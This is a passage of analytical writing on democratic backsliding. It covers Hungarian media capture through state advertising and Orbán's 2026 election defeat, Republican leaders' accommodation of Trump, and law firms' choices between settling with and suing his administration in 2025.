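To measure what the government received, Szeidl and Szucs listed scandals about the abuse of public money, chose keywords for each, and calculated the share of each outlet's online articles that mentioned at least one keyword. They then looked at three events. In August 2014 Origo, one of the two leading news portals, got a new editor, allegedly after government pressure over its investigation of a scandal. A subsidiary of the German company Telekom still owned Origo at the time. In February 2015 Simicska broke publicly with Orbán. In January 2016 Telekom sold Origo to a group connected to the central bank governor's cousin.

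| Event | Advertising by state-owned firms | Share of articles on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| New editor at Origo, 2014 | Up 17 to 21 points | Down 0.5 points |
| Simicska's break with Orbán, 2015 | His two dailies fell from over 60% to under 20% of newspaper advertising | *Magyar Nemzet* up 1.25 points |
| New owner at Origo, 2016 | Up 49 to 61 points | Down 1.65 points |

The Origo advertising figures are relative to private firms and to the period before the new editor, and the coverage figures are relative to comparable outlets. The changes in coverage look small because most articles have nothing to do with corruption. After the break, *Magyar Nemzet* gave corruption about 70% more space than a smaller right-wing daily with no link to Simicska, and it nearly caught up with *Népszabadság*.

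Simicska's billboards also helped Fidesz in election campaigns. Before 2009, political parties and private firms placed similar shares of their billboard advertising with the companies he was about to buy. In the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, Fidesz's share was 31 percentage points higher than that of private firms, while other parties' share was 22 points lower than that of private firms. Szeidl and Szucs conclude that the companies gave Fidesz discounts and limited the advertising space they sold to its opponents.

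### The cost of paying this way

Steered advertising is a wasteful way to pay someone, because the lottery company reaches fewer of the people it wants. Szeidl and Szucs estimate the waste by treating private firms' choices as the best allocation. If *s*\* is the share of a budget that private firms give an outlet, *s* the share that state firms give it, and σ a measure of how easily one outlet can replace another, the share of the budget wasted is roughly

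(1 / 2σ) × the sum over all outlets of *s*\* × ((*s* − *s*\*) / *s*\*)².

As an invented example, suppose private firms split their advertising equally between two papers, the state splits its own 80 to 20, and σ is 3. The sum is then 0.36 and the waste is about 6%. The waste grows with the square of the distortion, so doubling the distortion makes the waste about four times as large.

Szeidl and Szucs estimated values of σ from Hungarian prices. With those values, the estimated waste averaged 33% of the advertising budget across four markets and periods under right-wing governments, compared with 9% using a cautious value of 5. The values from Hungarian prices imply that passing $1 to a friendly owner cost the state about $1.90, which is an estimate of *τ* in Besley and Prat's model. The cautious value implies a cost of only about $1.10 to $1.30.

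Szeidl and Szucs infer from the higher figure that politicians valued friendly coverage almost twice as much as ordinary public spending. This assumes politicians minded the waste, but taxpayers bore the cost, so Orbán may have minded it less than a businessman spending his own money would have.

### Belief or payment

An owner may print friendly coverage because the government pays him or because he agrees with it. These motives are hard to distinguish when the government pays only owners who already agree with it. The published version of *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) separates them with a model that uses changes in coverage under the same owner.

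A simplified example with invented numbers shows how to separate the effects of an owner's views and state payments on corruption coverage, assuming that both matter. One paper devotes 1% of its articles to corruption while the state pays it and 2% after the payments stop. The owner is the same, so the payments seem to have suppressed one percentage point of coverage. A second outlet drops from 4% to 1% when a neutral owner sells it to a government ally whom the state pays. If payment again accounts for one point, the new owner's views account for the other two. Szeidl and Szucs found that owners' views and state payments were both important in Hungary.

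The method assumes that an owner's views stay the same when the money stops. Simicska's may have changed, because he was furious with Orbán, and anger may have led him to print things that losing income alone would not have. Origo's change of editor in 2014 is better evidence that payment affects coverage. Its owner, a German telecommunications company, had no obvious ideological reason to go easier on the Hungarian government, yet coverage of corruption fell while state advertising rose. The change was much smaller than the one after Origo was sold, when an owner friendly to the government took over and received far more advertising.

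Szeidl and Szucs also found that targeted advertising can change who owns the media. An outlet is worth more to investors who can expect state advertising, so investors friendly to the government will tend to outbid others. *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*, a study of Hungary, also treats state money as a way to remake the whole market. A government can therefore pay indirectly for sincere support by helping people who already agree with it become owners, without having to change any owner's mind.

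### Simicska leaves

On one day in February 2015, several leading journalists resigned from *Magyar Nemzet* and Simicska insulted Orbán in a series of interviews. Some of the journalists soon joined the state media. Because Simicska owned most of the press friendly to Orbán, he should have had strong leverage and been the ally most able to hurt Orbán by leaving.

Simicska did Orbán little lasting harm. When Simicska's main paper, *Magyar Nemzet*, began to report corruption, the smaller right-wing daily did not follow it. In the 2018 election he backed Jobbik, a nationalist opposition party, but Fidesz won another two-thirds majority. He closed *Magyar Nemzet* within days and sold his remaining companies that summer. A year after the election, a pro-government daily founded by the paper's former editor had taken the name *Magyar Nemzet*.

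Simicska may not have chosen to leave. State advertising in his papers had started to fall a few months before the public quarrel. Szeidl and Szucs suggest that Orbán, after his landslide in 2014, may have used his stronger position with voters to force out a partner who had become too powerful. If so, the break is weaker evidence about what a defector can do, because Orbán would have picked a moment when he could manage without Simicska.

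Simicska's wealth also made him vulnerable, because his construction company had grown on public contracts and his media on state advertising. Private investors could see what happened to both, so Orbán did not have to silence Simicska to discourage others from following him. Telex's *€1.1 billion reward handed to pro-government Hungarian media* (2025) cites an analysis that found the same pattern more widely, with state money keeping loss-making outlets going until their owners fell out of favour.

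### Several owners, then none

After the break, Orbán's allies built a new friendly press with several owners. Andy Vajna, a film producer and government commissioner, bought the television channel TV2. The group connected to the central bank governor's cousin owned Origo. Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán and mayor of their village, Felcsút, took over the publisher Mediaworks and its regional dailies in October 2016. Mediaworks had shut down *Népszabadság* earlier that month.

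Szeidl and Szucs found no direct business ties among the owners of the three new outlets they studied, and each owner was connected to Orbán in a different way. They compare this to divide and rule. Orbán had risked losing most of the friendly press in one quarrel when it had a single dominant owner, but with several owners he could do without any one of them, as Montesinos could do without any one of his legislators.

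Mészáros, a former gas fitter, became one of the richest people in Hungary within a few years. Much of his fortune came from construction and other businesses that depended on public contracts. *Growth by Intervention* (2026), a study of state demand in Hungarian construction since 2010, classifies 29 building firms as politically connected, one of them on weaker evidence. Political connections are common in construction everywhere, so a comparison with another country is useful. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026) compares how profits were divided among sectors in Hungary and in Czechia, which faced similar economic conditions. The division shifted in Hungary, but there was no comparable shift in Czechia. The study attributes Hungary's shift to political favours and identifies public procurement as one of the main ways of limiting competition. The comparison can't exclude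 every other difference between the two countries, but it makes general economic trends a poor explanation.

For someone like Mészáros, a newspaper could lose money every year and still be worth keeping if it helped to protect the contracts. This is why friendly owners kept buying outlets. Tech Policy Press' *Old Tricks, New Tech* notes that they often did so shortly before elections, and that the outlets quickly changed their editorial line.

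In November 2018 Mészáros and other owners donated more than 400 pro-government outlets to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation. A week later the government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. Businessmen rarely give companies away, so many of these owners had probably never regarded the outlets as fully their own.

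Pooling the outlets in a foundation meant that no owner could leave and take the newspapers with him, as Simicska had. It also made the outlets easier to run as a group, with the same articles appearing in many regional papers. The disadvantage, which became clear only in 2026, was that hundreds of outlets depended on one organisation and one source of money.

### An insider runs against Orbán

Péter Magyar was a lawyer who had held well-paid posts at state companies and had been married to Judit Varga, the justice minister. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that the president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Varga, who had countersigned the pardon, left politics. Magyar gave up his posts the same day and accused the government of hiding behind the two women. He then gave the YouTube channel Partizán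 a long interview about how the system worked from the inside. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of under ten million people.

In March 2024 Magyar published a recording in which Varga said that officials had tried to alter documents in a corruption case. She replied that he had intimidated her into saying it, which he denied. He took over a small party, Tisza, and led it to almost 30% of the vote in the European election that June.

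In the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, turnout reached a record 79.56%. The final vote shares come from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) and the seats from bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026):

| Party | Party-list vote | Seats (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.18% | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally KDNP | 38.61% | 52 |
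| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 5.63% | 6 |

The election rules that Fidesz had written helped produce this result. Gizińska (2026), in *Elections in Hungary*, points out that they reward the winning party, and Tisza turned 53% of the vote into 71% of the seats. It needed 133 seats to amend the constitution and the roughly 60 special laws that govern state institutions, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*. Orbán's successor now had a majority of the size that Orbán had used to entrench his power, and could use it to undo those changes.

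### Why the captured media did not save him

The economy is the simplest explanation. Inflation passed 25% at the start of 2023, the highest in the European Union, and friendly television can't hide food prices as easily as it can hide a scandal. The economy hardly grew in the three years before the election, and the EU was withholding billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law. Orbán's victories in 2018 and 2022 had followed years of mostly good growth, so the timing fits.

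Corruption explains the timing less well. Voters had heard about it for years, including from Simicska's newspaper, and had re-elected Orbán three times. They may have become less willing to tolerate rich friends of the government once they felt poorer. If so, the effects of the economy and corruption combined, and election results cannot show how much each contributed.

Magyar's past in Fidesz gave him an advantage that earlier challengers lacked. The government could not easily present him as a remnant of the unpopular left-wing governments before 2010, and conservative voters could support him without changing their politics. Having benefited from the system made his account of it believable, although it could also have made him look like a hypocrite. He had much less to lose than Simicska, because once he had resigned from his state posts, the government had no contracts or advertising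 to take away from him.

He also solved a coordination problem for opposition voters. Six opposition parties ran together in 2022 and won about 34% of the vote, so unity alone was not enough. In 2026 voters who wanted Orbán out could see from the European election which party to back, and no other party of the centre or left won a seat. No one can tell from one case whether an equally energetic outsider would have done as well in the same economic conditions.

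Transitions' *Diminishing returns on media capture* offers the remaining explanation, arguing that captured outlets had become a weaker political tool because of changes in how people get information. Fidesz had spent years using money to gain control of newspapers, radio and television, while audiences were moving to places where that control mattered less. State companies could withhold advertising from a newspaper, but they could not stop a video such as Magyar's interview on Partizán from spreading on YouTube. In Venezuela, too, closing RCTV had helped Chávez less in places where viewers could switch to another critical channel.

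Transitions lists this as one of several causes, which seems right. Hungarians already used YouTube and Facebook in 2022, when Fidesz won 54% of the vote. The new channels probably allowed Magyar to become known, but they would have mattered less without a message that many people were ready to hear. Fidesz also kept about 2.46 million votes, down from about 3.06 million in 2022. Tisza won 3.39 million, far more than the united opposition had in 2022. The captured outlets may still have helped Fidesz keep loyal supporters, even though they failed to persuade anyone else.

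### The allies after the defeat

The media group broke up quickly. Czinkóczi's *Hivatalosan is bejelentette a leépítéseket a Mediaworks* (2026) reports that Mediaworks announced job cuts on 15 June, about a month after Magyar's government took office, and blamed changes in how people consume media. Political Wire's *Orban's Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that hundreds of Mediaworks journalists received notice that week and that several titles were to close. The website Pestisrácok dismissed its entire staff. *Magyar Nemzet* dismissed half of its staff and planned to become a weekly from August, according to Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026).

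HVG's *Egy hazug világ szilánkokra tört* (2026) reports that Magyar recalled having predicted that these outlets would collapse without state support. Bábel's *Tanács Zoltán a fideszes médiabirodalom összeomlásáról* (2026) reports that Zoltán Tanács, a politician from his party, took the cuts as the owners' admission that the company had never been viable on the market. Both men had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports them, because the collapse came only weeks after the government changed, while reading habits had been changing for years. The collapse also suggests that payment mattered more than belief to whoever had been covering the losses. Rich owners who believed in the cause could have kept the papers going, though by June their fortunes were in some danger too.

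That month Gyenis (2026), in *Tőkéstárs vagy tettestárs?*, reported that the stock market had begun to price in trouble for the banks of Mészáros and of István Tiborcz, Orbán's son-in-law. In the months before the election, the Orbán government had bought three road-toll companies for about 64.5 billion forints, two of them from a fund linked to Mészáros. A review ordered by the new transport minister found that one contract left the company's 2025 profit with the seller, and in August the fund returned 2.3 billion forints to the state (Népszava's *Vitézy Dávid* (2026)). Pester Lloyd's *Mészáros Lőrinc verkauft V-Híd an österreichische PORR* (2026) reported that by October Mészáros had agreed to sell V-Híd, his most important construction firm, to the Austrian company PORR. Mészáros seems to be protecting what he can of his assets, and none of these decisions helps Orbán return to power.

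The new government could also be tempted to misuse its powers over the media. Novinky's *V Maďarsku končí web nakloněný Orbánovi* (2026) reported that in September the finance minister ordered the removal of the head of the company that publishes Mandiner, a pro-Orbán website. He was also the site's editor-in-chief. Such decisions may be necessary to wind up a propaganda system that depended on public money, but the minister could use the same power to remove other editors.

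Independent outlets are freer than they were, but their audiences have shrunk and donors have left since the change of government, according to naTemat's *Obalili Orbána i wpadli w pułapkę. Paradoks wolnych mediów na Węgrzech*. Some of their supporters had presumably been paying to oppose Orbán.

The state is still pursuing the fortunes made under him. On 4 December 2026 the head of its new asset recovery agency warned that nobody should feel untouchable (Euronews' *Глава ведомства по возврату госимущества Венгрии* (2026)).

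## The United States, 2015–2026: Republican leaders and Donald Trump

Péter Magyar left Orbán's system and then ran against it, whereas most Republican leaders opposed Donald Trump while he was an outsider and accepted him once he had won over their party's voters. In February 2021, 43 of the 50 Republican senators voted to acquit him in his impeachment trial. A conviction would have let the Senate vote to bar him from office permanently. He returned to the presidency in 2025.

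People disagree about whether Trump is an elected aggrandizer. Critics cite his efforts to overturn his 2020 defeat, which included urging state officials and his own vice president to set aside the result, and his pressure on law firms and media companies since 2025. His defenders reply that the constitution puts the president in charge of the executive branch, so a president who dismisses officials nobody elected is restoring democratic control. That is a reasonable defence of some dismissals, but it does not justify his efforts to overturn the election.

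### How party leaders lost control of the nomination

For most of American history, politicians chose the presidential candidates. Primary elections existed from the early twentieth century, but the delegates chosen in them did not have to support the winner. Levitsky and Ziblatt write in The New Republic that a Democratic commission proposed binding primaries after the party's riotous 1968 convention, and that both parties adopted them before the 1972 election.

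Party leaders kept some influence through what the writer Arthur Hadley called the "invisible primary", the competition for donors, endorsements and press coverage before anyone votes. That influence shrank as candidates found other sources of money and publicity. Levitsky and Ziblatt count one outsider, General Dwight Eisenhower, who publicly sought either party's nomination between 1945 and 1968. They count eighteen between 1996 and 2016, thirteen of them Republicans.

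Trump came last in the invisible primary. In *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt report that when voting began in Iowa in February 2016, Jeb Bush had 31 endorsements from governors, senators and members of the House, Marco Rubio had 27, and Trump had none. Trump gained his first two endorsements only after he won South Carolina. By one estimate, he received free media coverage worth up to $2 billion during the primaries, so he could do without the party's help.

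Republican officeholders spread their endorsements over at least ten of Trump's sixteen rivals for the nomination. Most would have preferred almost any of these rivals to Trump, but they struggled to unite behind one because each candidate wanted the others to withdraw. Trump was already well ahead when Mitt Romney, the party's 2012 nominee, called him a "fraud" in March 2016.

The party still had one formal way to stop Trump. A 112-member panel could have proposed new convention rules freeing the delegates to vote as they liked, and several groups campaigned for this. Levitsky and Ziblatt call the idea "pure wishful thinking", because Trump had won nearly fourteen million votes. A party that asks people to vote and then discards the result will struggle to call itself democratic. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that the tension between screening candidates and respecting the vote is inescapable.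 The old system, in which party leaders chose the nominee, kept out dangerous candidates but also excluded most women, minorities and poor people from the choice.

### The choice in the general election

Levitsky and Ziblatt therefore mainly blame Republican leaders for what they did after the nomination. They say Trump showed all four of their warning signs during the campaign. He would not promise to accept defeat, said his opponent Hillary Clinton should go to prison, encouraged supporters to rough up protesters, and threatened to punish critical newspapers. They think Richard Nixon was the only other major-party candidate in a century to show even one.

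In their view this left Republican leaders with a duty to endorse Clinton, but hardly any did. On the eve of the election *The Washington Post* listed 78 Republicans who had publicly endorsed her, and the only one holding elected office was Richard Hanna, a congressman about to retire. John McCain, Romney and several others refused to endorse either Trump or Clinton. Paul Ryan and Mitch McConnell, who led the party in the House and the Senate, endorsed Trump, as did his defeated rivals Rubio and Ted Cruz. By Levitsky and Ziblatt's later test, this was semi-loyal behaviour.

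Levitsky and Ziblatt believe that Trump would have lost if Republican leaders had united in refusing to support him. Their evidence comes from Europe. In France in 2017, the defeated conservative candidate, François Fillon, asked his voters to support Emmanuel Macron against the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen. About half did, a third abstained and a sixth chose Le Pen. In Austria's 2016 presidential runoff, several conservative leaders backed the Green candidate against the far-right one. Levitsky and Ziblatt cite exit polls in which 55% of the conservative party's supporters said they had voted for the Green.

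The comparison is imperfect. The French and Austrian conservatives' own candidates had already lost, so their voters had to choose someone else. Republican leaders would have been asking voters to abandon a nominee they had just chosen over the leaders' objections, and Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the leaders' attacks in the spring may have backfired. But Trump won the presidency by fewer than 80,000 votes in total across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, so even a small number of defections could have changed the result.

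There is also a democratic defence of what the leaders did. They owed their offices to Republican voters, most of whom wanted Trump, and many of the leaders sincerely thought a Clinton presidency would be worse. According to a later essay in The New Republic, Levitsky and Ziblatt blame elite malpractice, whereas other writers blamed voters' growing disaffection with democracy. If voters were the main cause, leaders who resisted would probably have lost their jobs without changing much. This defence is stronger for 2016, when Trump had no record in office, than for 2021.

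### The second impeachment

On 6 January 2021 Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was confirming his defeat. The House impeached him a week later, with ten of its 211 Republicans voting in favor. On 13 February, after he had left office, 57 senators, including seven Republicans, voted to convict him. Conviction needed 67 votes. It would have allowed the Senate to bar him from future office by a simple majority.

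These votes are the best available measure of how many Republican politicians would use a blocking power against Trump, because each had to choose in public and all had seen the same events. McConnell voted to acquit, arguing that the Senate could not try a former president, then said that Trump was "practically and morally responsible" for the attack. The seven Republican senators who voted to convict needed ten more to join them. McConnell might have persuaded some of his colleagues to do so, as Kaas may have persuaded Centre Party deputies to vote for the Enabling Act in 1933.

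Most of the seventeen Republicans who voted against Trump had left Congress by the start of 2025, and only one will remain after January 2027:

| What happened afterwards | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Retired or resigned | 5 | 4 |
| Lost a primary | 4 | 1 |
| Lost to a Democrat in November 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| In office after January 2027 | 0 | 1 |

Nine of them entered another primary, and five of those lost one, a very high rate for sitting members of Congress. Liz Cheney, Tom Rice, Peter Meijer and Jaime Herrera Beutler all lost in 2022. Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana lost in May 2026, although he was the Senate leadership's preferred candidate (Touchberry, 2026, *Trump-backed Letlow takes on Fleming in Louisiana Senate runoff*). He had spent a year trying to keep Trump from turning on him, but Trump endorsed Julia Letlow, who took nearly 45% of the vote. Cassidy came third with nearly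 25% (Beaumont and Brook, 2026, *US Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary*).

Primary rules seem to have affected who kept their seats. Dan Newhouse of Washington state, David Valadao of California and Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska all won re-election in 2022 in states where every candidate runs on one primary ballot, so Democrats and independents could help them. Cassidy had also won under a system open to all voters, but Louisiana switched to party primaries for 2026. An open ballot did not always protect incumbents, since Herrera Beutler lost under the same rules as Newhouse.

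The two losses to Democrats had little to do with impeachment. Republican voters had punished some of the seventeen for opposing Trump, but these two lost because of a national swing against his party. David Valadao, one of the last two of the ten House Republicans who had voted to impeach Trump, lost his seat (CBS News (2026), *House Republican David Valadao, who voted for Trump's impeachment, loses reelection*). He was among five Republican incumbents whom California's voters removed under new district lines favourable to Democrats (Miller (2026), *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*). Senator Susan Collins lost in Maine, which Trump had lost by about 7 points in 2024 (Stanton (2026), *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*).

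### Reward, fear and agreement

A Republican who voted to acquit Trump may have wanted something from him, feared him, or agreed with him. The timing of decisions helps distinguish these motives.

Rewards probably mattered most in 2016. In May of that year, Trump published a list of judges from whom he would choose a Supreme Court nominee. This public promise was worth more to conservatives than a private one, because everyone could see if he broke it. In his first term he appointed three justices and signed a large tax cut. Some people also gained office. JD Vance, who had called himself a "Never Trump" conservative in 2016, won a Senate seat with Trump's endorsement in 2022 and became vice president in 2025. But in February 2021 Trump had just lost power and had no posts to give, so immediate rewards explain little about why the Senate acquitted him.

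Fear was still a reason to acquit Trump then, because he could endorse a primary challenger whether or not he held office. If that fear was decisive, senators who did not face another election should have been more willing to convict. Two of the four Republicans who had already announced that they would not run again voted to convict, compared with one of the sixteen others whose seats were up in 2022 (Murkowski) and four of the thirty whose terms ran longer. This pattern is consistent with fear of primaries, but the numbers are tiny, and retiring senators may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

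Some members feared violence too. Romney later recalled a Republican congressman who had wanted to vote for impeachment but worried about his family's safety. Such accounts are second-hand, and nobody knows how many votes this fear changed.

Agreement is harder to measure. Two of the four retiring senators voted to acquit although they faced no primary, and they may have accepted McConnell's legal argument or thought that Trump's conduct did not justify conviction. Levitsky and Ziblatt use Ermakoff's term "ideological collusion" for cases in which a leader's programme overlaps enough with that of mainstream politicians to make surrender attractive. Republicans agreed with Trump on much of taxes, judges and immigration. Levitsky and Ziblatt also argue that restraint in American politics began to decline long before Trump, with Newt Gingrich's combative Republicans in the 1980s and 1990s, and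 they fault Democrats for blocking judges under George W. Bush. By 2021, many Republicans had spent their whole careers in a political culture in which helping the other side was considered the worst thing a member could do.

### Why a party cannot threaten a popular leader

A party often wants its leader to believe it will remove him if he attacks democratic checks. *Charismatic Leaders and Democratic Backsliding* (Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, 2023) models why this threat may not be credible. The leader decides whether to attempt a takeover, and the party then keeps or removes him. If it removes him, the danger ends, but the party enters the next election divided and without its best campaigner. If it keeps him, the attempt fails and an ordinary election follows with probability *σ*, which represents the strength of the country's institutions.

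Let *ρ*₁ be the party's chance of winning that election with the leader and *ρ*₀ its chance without him. *D* is how much worse the party thinks the other side's policies are than its own, and *κ* is what it would lose if democracy ended. With these payoffs, the party keeps the leader when

*D* × [(1 − *σ*) + *σρ*₁ − *ρ*₀] > (1 − *σ*) × *κ*.

The term in square brackets is how much keeping him raises the party's chance of getting its policies. Charisma raises *ρ*₁ but not *ρ*₀, because a leader's personal following leaves with him.

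Suppose, using invented numbers, that *D* is 10, *κ* is 20, institutions stop nine attempts in ten, and the party has a 30% chance of winning without its leader. An ordinary leader raises that chance to 35%. Keeping him is worth 1.15 to the party, less than the expected damage of 2, so the party would remove him if he made an attempt. He knows this, so he doesn't make one. A charismatic leader raises the chance to 50%. Keeping him is worth 2.5, so the party would tolerate an attempt, and he knows that. Polarization has a similar effect. If *D* doubles to 20, keeping even the ordinary leader is worth 2.3, so the party would restrain neither leader.

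The party in this example dislikes autocracy and has taken no bribe, but it doesn't punish the leader because that would give power to its opponents. It dislikes them more than it fears a takeover that will probably fail.

To test the theory, Hollyer and colleagues collected data on 936 leaders of democracies between 1950 and 2020. Charisma is hard to measure, so they instead recorded whether each leader had come to power without first holding high national office or governing a state. Only 79 had, including Trump. In a self-coup, a leader ends democracy and stays in power, as Fujimori did in 1992. This happened eight times under these outsiders and ten times under the other 857 leaders. After adjusting for national income, military background and other differences, they estimate that a self-coup was about 8.3 times as likely under an outsider. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly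 be anywhere from about 3 to 21.

Hollyer and colleagues also found that governing parties led by outsiders were about a third of a standard deviation more subservient to their leaders, on a scale based on expert ratings, and about half a standard deviation less committed to democratic norms. These are correlations, and a party that is already weak may be more likely both to pick an outsider and to obey him. Outsider status is also a rough substitute for charisma, since it leaves out Barack Obama and Narendra Modi. The theory implies that outsiders should dominate their parties most where polarization is high, but the link between outsider leadership and subservience was just as strong where polarization was low, and the researchers cannot explain why.

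### Courts and elections as a reason to stand aside

Some critics of the abdication thesis point out that Trump's opponents have kept winning. In 2020 judges, including some he had appointed, rejected his challenges to the election, and he left office. In 2025 federal judges blocked his orders against the law firms that sued. In November 2026 his party lost both chambers of Congress. Democrats won 12 of 15 House districts that several states had redrawn mid-decade to help Republicans, according to a Brookings count in Hindustan Times' *How Democrats broke into Republican America* (2026).

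All this is good evidence that American elections remain competitive, though Orbán also lost an election held under rules he had written. It is weaker evidence that Republican leaders defended democratic checks, because most of the resistance came from judges and voters.

Strong institutions may even have made it easier for Republican leaders to do nothing. In the example above, the party kept its charismatic leader partly because his attempt had only a 10% chance of success. If the chance were 50%, keeping him would be worth 4.5 and cost 10, and the party would remove him. Hollyer and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that parties tolerate more where institutions are weak. But their formula weighs the party's gain against the full loss *κ*, rather than the loss multiplied by the chance that the takeover succeeds. In their data, how long a country had been a democracy had no clear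 relationship with how subservient its parties were. A senator in 2021 could acquit Trump with a fairly clear conscience if they relied on the courts and the voters to deal with him, much as Papen had relied on Hindenburg.

### Resisting and yielding before the midterms

The most successful Republican revolt of Trump's second term began with four House members. In November 2025 Thomas Massie, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Nancy Mace and Lauren Boebert joined Democrats to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They used a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House bypass its leaders, and the Republican majority was so small that their four signatures were enough. Once a vote was certain, almost nobody wanted to be on the losing side, and the bill passed 427 to 1. Trump, who had opposed the bill, signed it.

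Rahmanan (2026) points out in *The Last Stand of Trump's Four Epstein Rebels* that Massie, Greene, Mace and Boebert will all be out of Congress by January 2027. Only Massie lost to a challenger Trump had backed. Greene resigned after falling out with Trump, Mace ran for governor, and Boebert lost to a Democrat.

Trump's endorsement was powerful in the Republican primaries of spring 2026. Challengers he supported defeated Senator John Cornyn of Texas and five Indiana state senators, as well as Massie and Cassidy. His candidates for governor lost primaries in Iowa and Georgia in June, but neither race was an attempt to remove an incumbent who had crossed him. Other Republicans could see that incumbents who had crossed him were losing their primaries.

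In June several Republican senators opposed Trump's war in Iran. He berated them at a meeting in the Capitol, and they reversed course. *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (Jalonick, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the late-night vote that followed as an attempt to appease him.

A month later the same senators resisted Trump's demands to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to vote. John Thune, the majority leader, responded, "Show me how this ends" (Elliott (2026), in *John Thune Isn't Bowing to Trump's Pressure*). When the White House said Trump's patience with Thune was running out, Republican senators backed Thune (Touchberry (2026), in *GOP rallies around Thune after White House dustup over SAVE Act*). In August they ended an overnight standoff without passing the bill and postponed the issue until September,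 according to Associated Press' *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act* (2026).

One likely reason for the difference is that Thune took the pressure over the voting bill on himself. Senators only had to support their own leader, and their public statements let each of them see that the others were doing the same. A senator who opposed the war had to break with the president individually. Republicans may also have found it harder to oppose a president during a war.

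### After November 2026

Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans in the midterms, the most since 1958, and at least 46 House seats. A Pew survey published in October had put Trump's approval at 30%. He blamed the candidates (PBS News (2026), in *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates*), though many were his own choices. In Texas, Ken Paxton, who had beaten Cornyn with Trump's support, lost the seat to the Democrat James Talarico (Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Cornyn might have lost too, but the race shows that threats against individual members can keep them obedient even when the party as a whole would do better by resisting. The model of Hollyer and colleagues leaves this out because it treats the party as a single actor.

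The model predicts that a party will become more willing to resist its leader when he stops winning votes, and this seems to be happening. Thune acknowledged within days that more Republicans might distance themselves from Trump (Raw Story's *Trump smacked with blunt warning* (2026)). In *Republican Defections*, Kuttner (2026) expects many Republicans to work with Democrats in the new Congress. On 4 December, Political Wire's *Republicans Ramp Up Resistance to Trump* (2026) quoted a report in The Hill that Republican lawmakers, after nearly two years of deference, were resisting Trump more forcefully over the Iran war, some of his nominees and a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia.

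This resistance is a month old, and its participants have so far suffered little for it. Trump's hold over them also depends on Republican primary voters, who may like him much better than the country does. Crawford (2026), in *Trump Just Lost His Impeachment Shield*, argues that senators now have less reason to fear a primary challenge. He calculates that Democrats, with up to 56 seats, would need at least 11 Republicans to convict Trump in a third impeachment trial, compared with 17 in 2021. Of the seven Republicans who voted to convict that year, only Murkowski will still be in the Senate.

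## The United States, 2025–2026: law firms and media owners choose between settling and suing

Republican members of Congress depend on primary voters, whom Trump could turn against them. Large law firms and media companies depend on clients and regulators, and in his second term Trump pressured them through both. Nine law firms made deals with him in the spring of 2025, while four others sued the government and won. The firms all faced the same president within a few weeks of one another, so their choices are easier to compare than those of gatekeepers in different countries.

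### What the orders threatened

After winning the 2024 election, Trump said his administration would go after many law firms because they were "very dishonest people". On 25 February 2025 he told agencies to suspend the security clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the prosecutor who had brought two criminal cases against Trump. Over the next six weeks he issued executive orders against five more firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Jenner & Block and WilmerHale had employed lawyers who investigated Trump's first campaign.

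The orders aimed to suspend the lawyers' security clearances and keep them out of federal buildings and away from officials. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firm, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure requirement was probably the most dangerous part, because a company that sells aircraft to the Pentagon has a lot to lose by keeping a law firm the president dislikes and can easily hire another.

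The government also put pressure on law firms through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against workplace discrimination. On 17 March the EEOC wrote to twenty large firms asking about their diversity programmes.

Large law firms can help check the government because they have the staff and money to bring big cases against it, often for free. In April 2026, a group of 18 scholars told an appeals court that leaders in backsliding democracies use similar tactics against lawyers to weaken their opponents (States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

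### Nine deals and four lawsuits

Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025, and the next day a judge temporarily blocked most of the order against it. Paul Weiss hired outside lawyers in case it had to sue, but its chairman, Brad Karp, met Trump in the Oval Office and made a deal, which Trump announced on 20 March. The firm promised not to discriminate against conservative lawyers or clients, to dismantle its diversity programmes, and to give $40 million in free legal work to causes such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism. Trump then withdrew his order against Paul Weiss.

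Eight other firms followed within about three weeks:

| Deal announced in 2025 | Firms | Free work promised by each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| 28 March to 2 April | Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank | $100 million |
| 11 April | Cadwalader | $100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million |

The nine firms promised a total of $940 million. Paul Weiss promised the least, even though it was the only one under an executive order. One explanation is that its deal, as the first, was worth the most to Trump, and each new deal made it harder for the next firm to refuse. Another is that Kirkland and Latham are much bigger than Paul Weiss and could afford to promise more.

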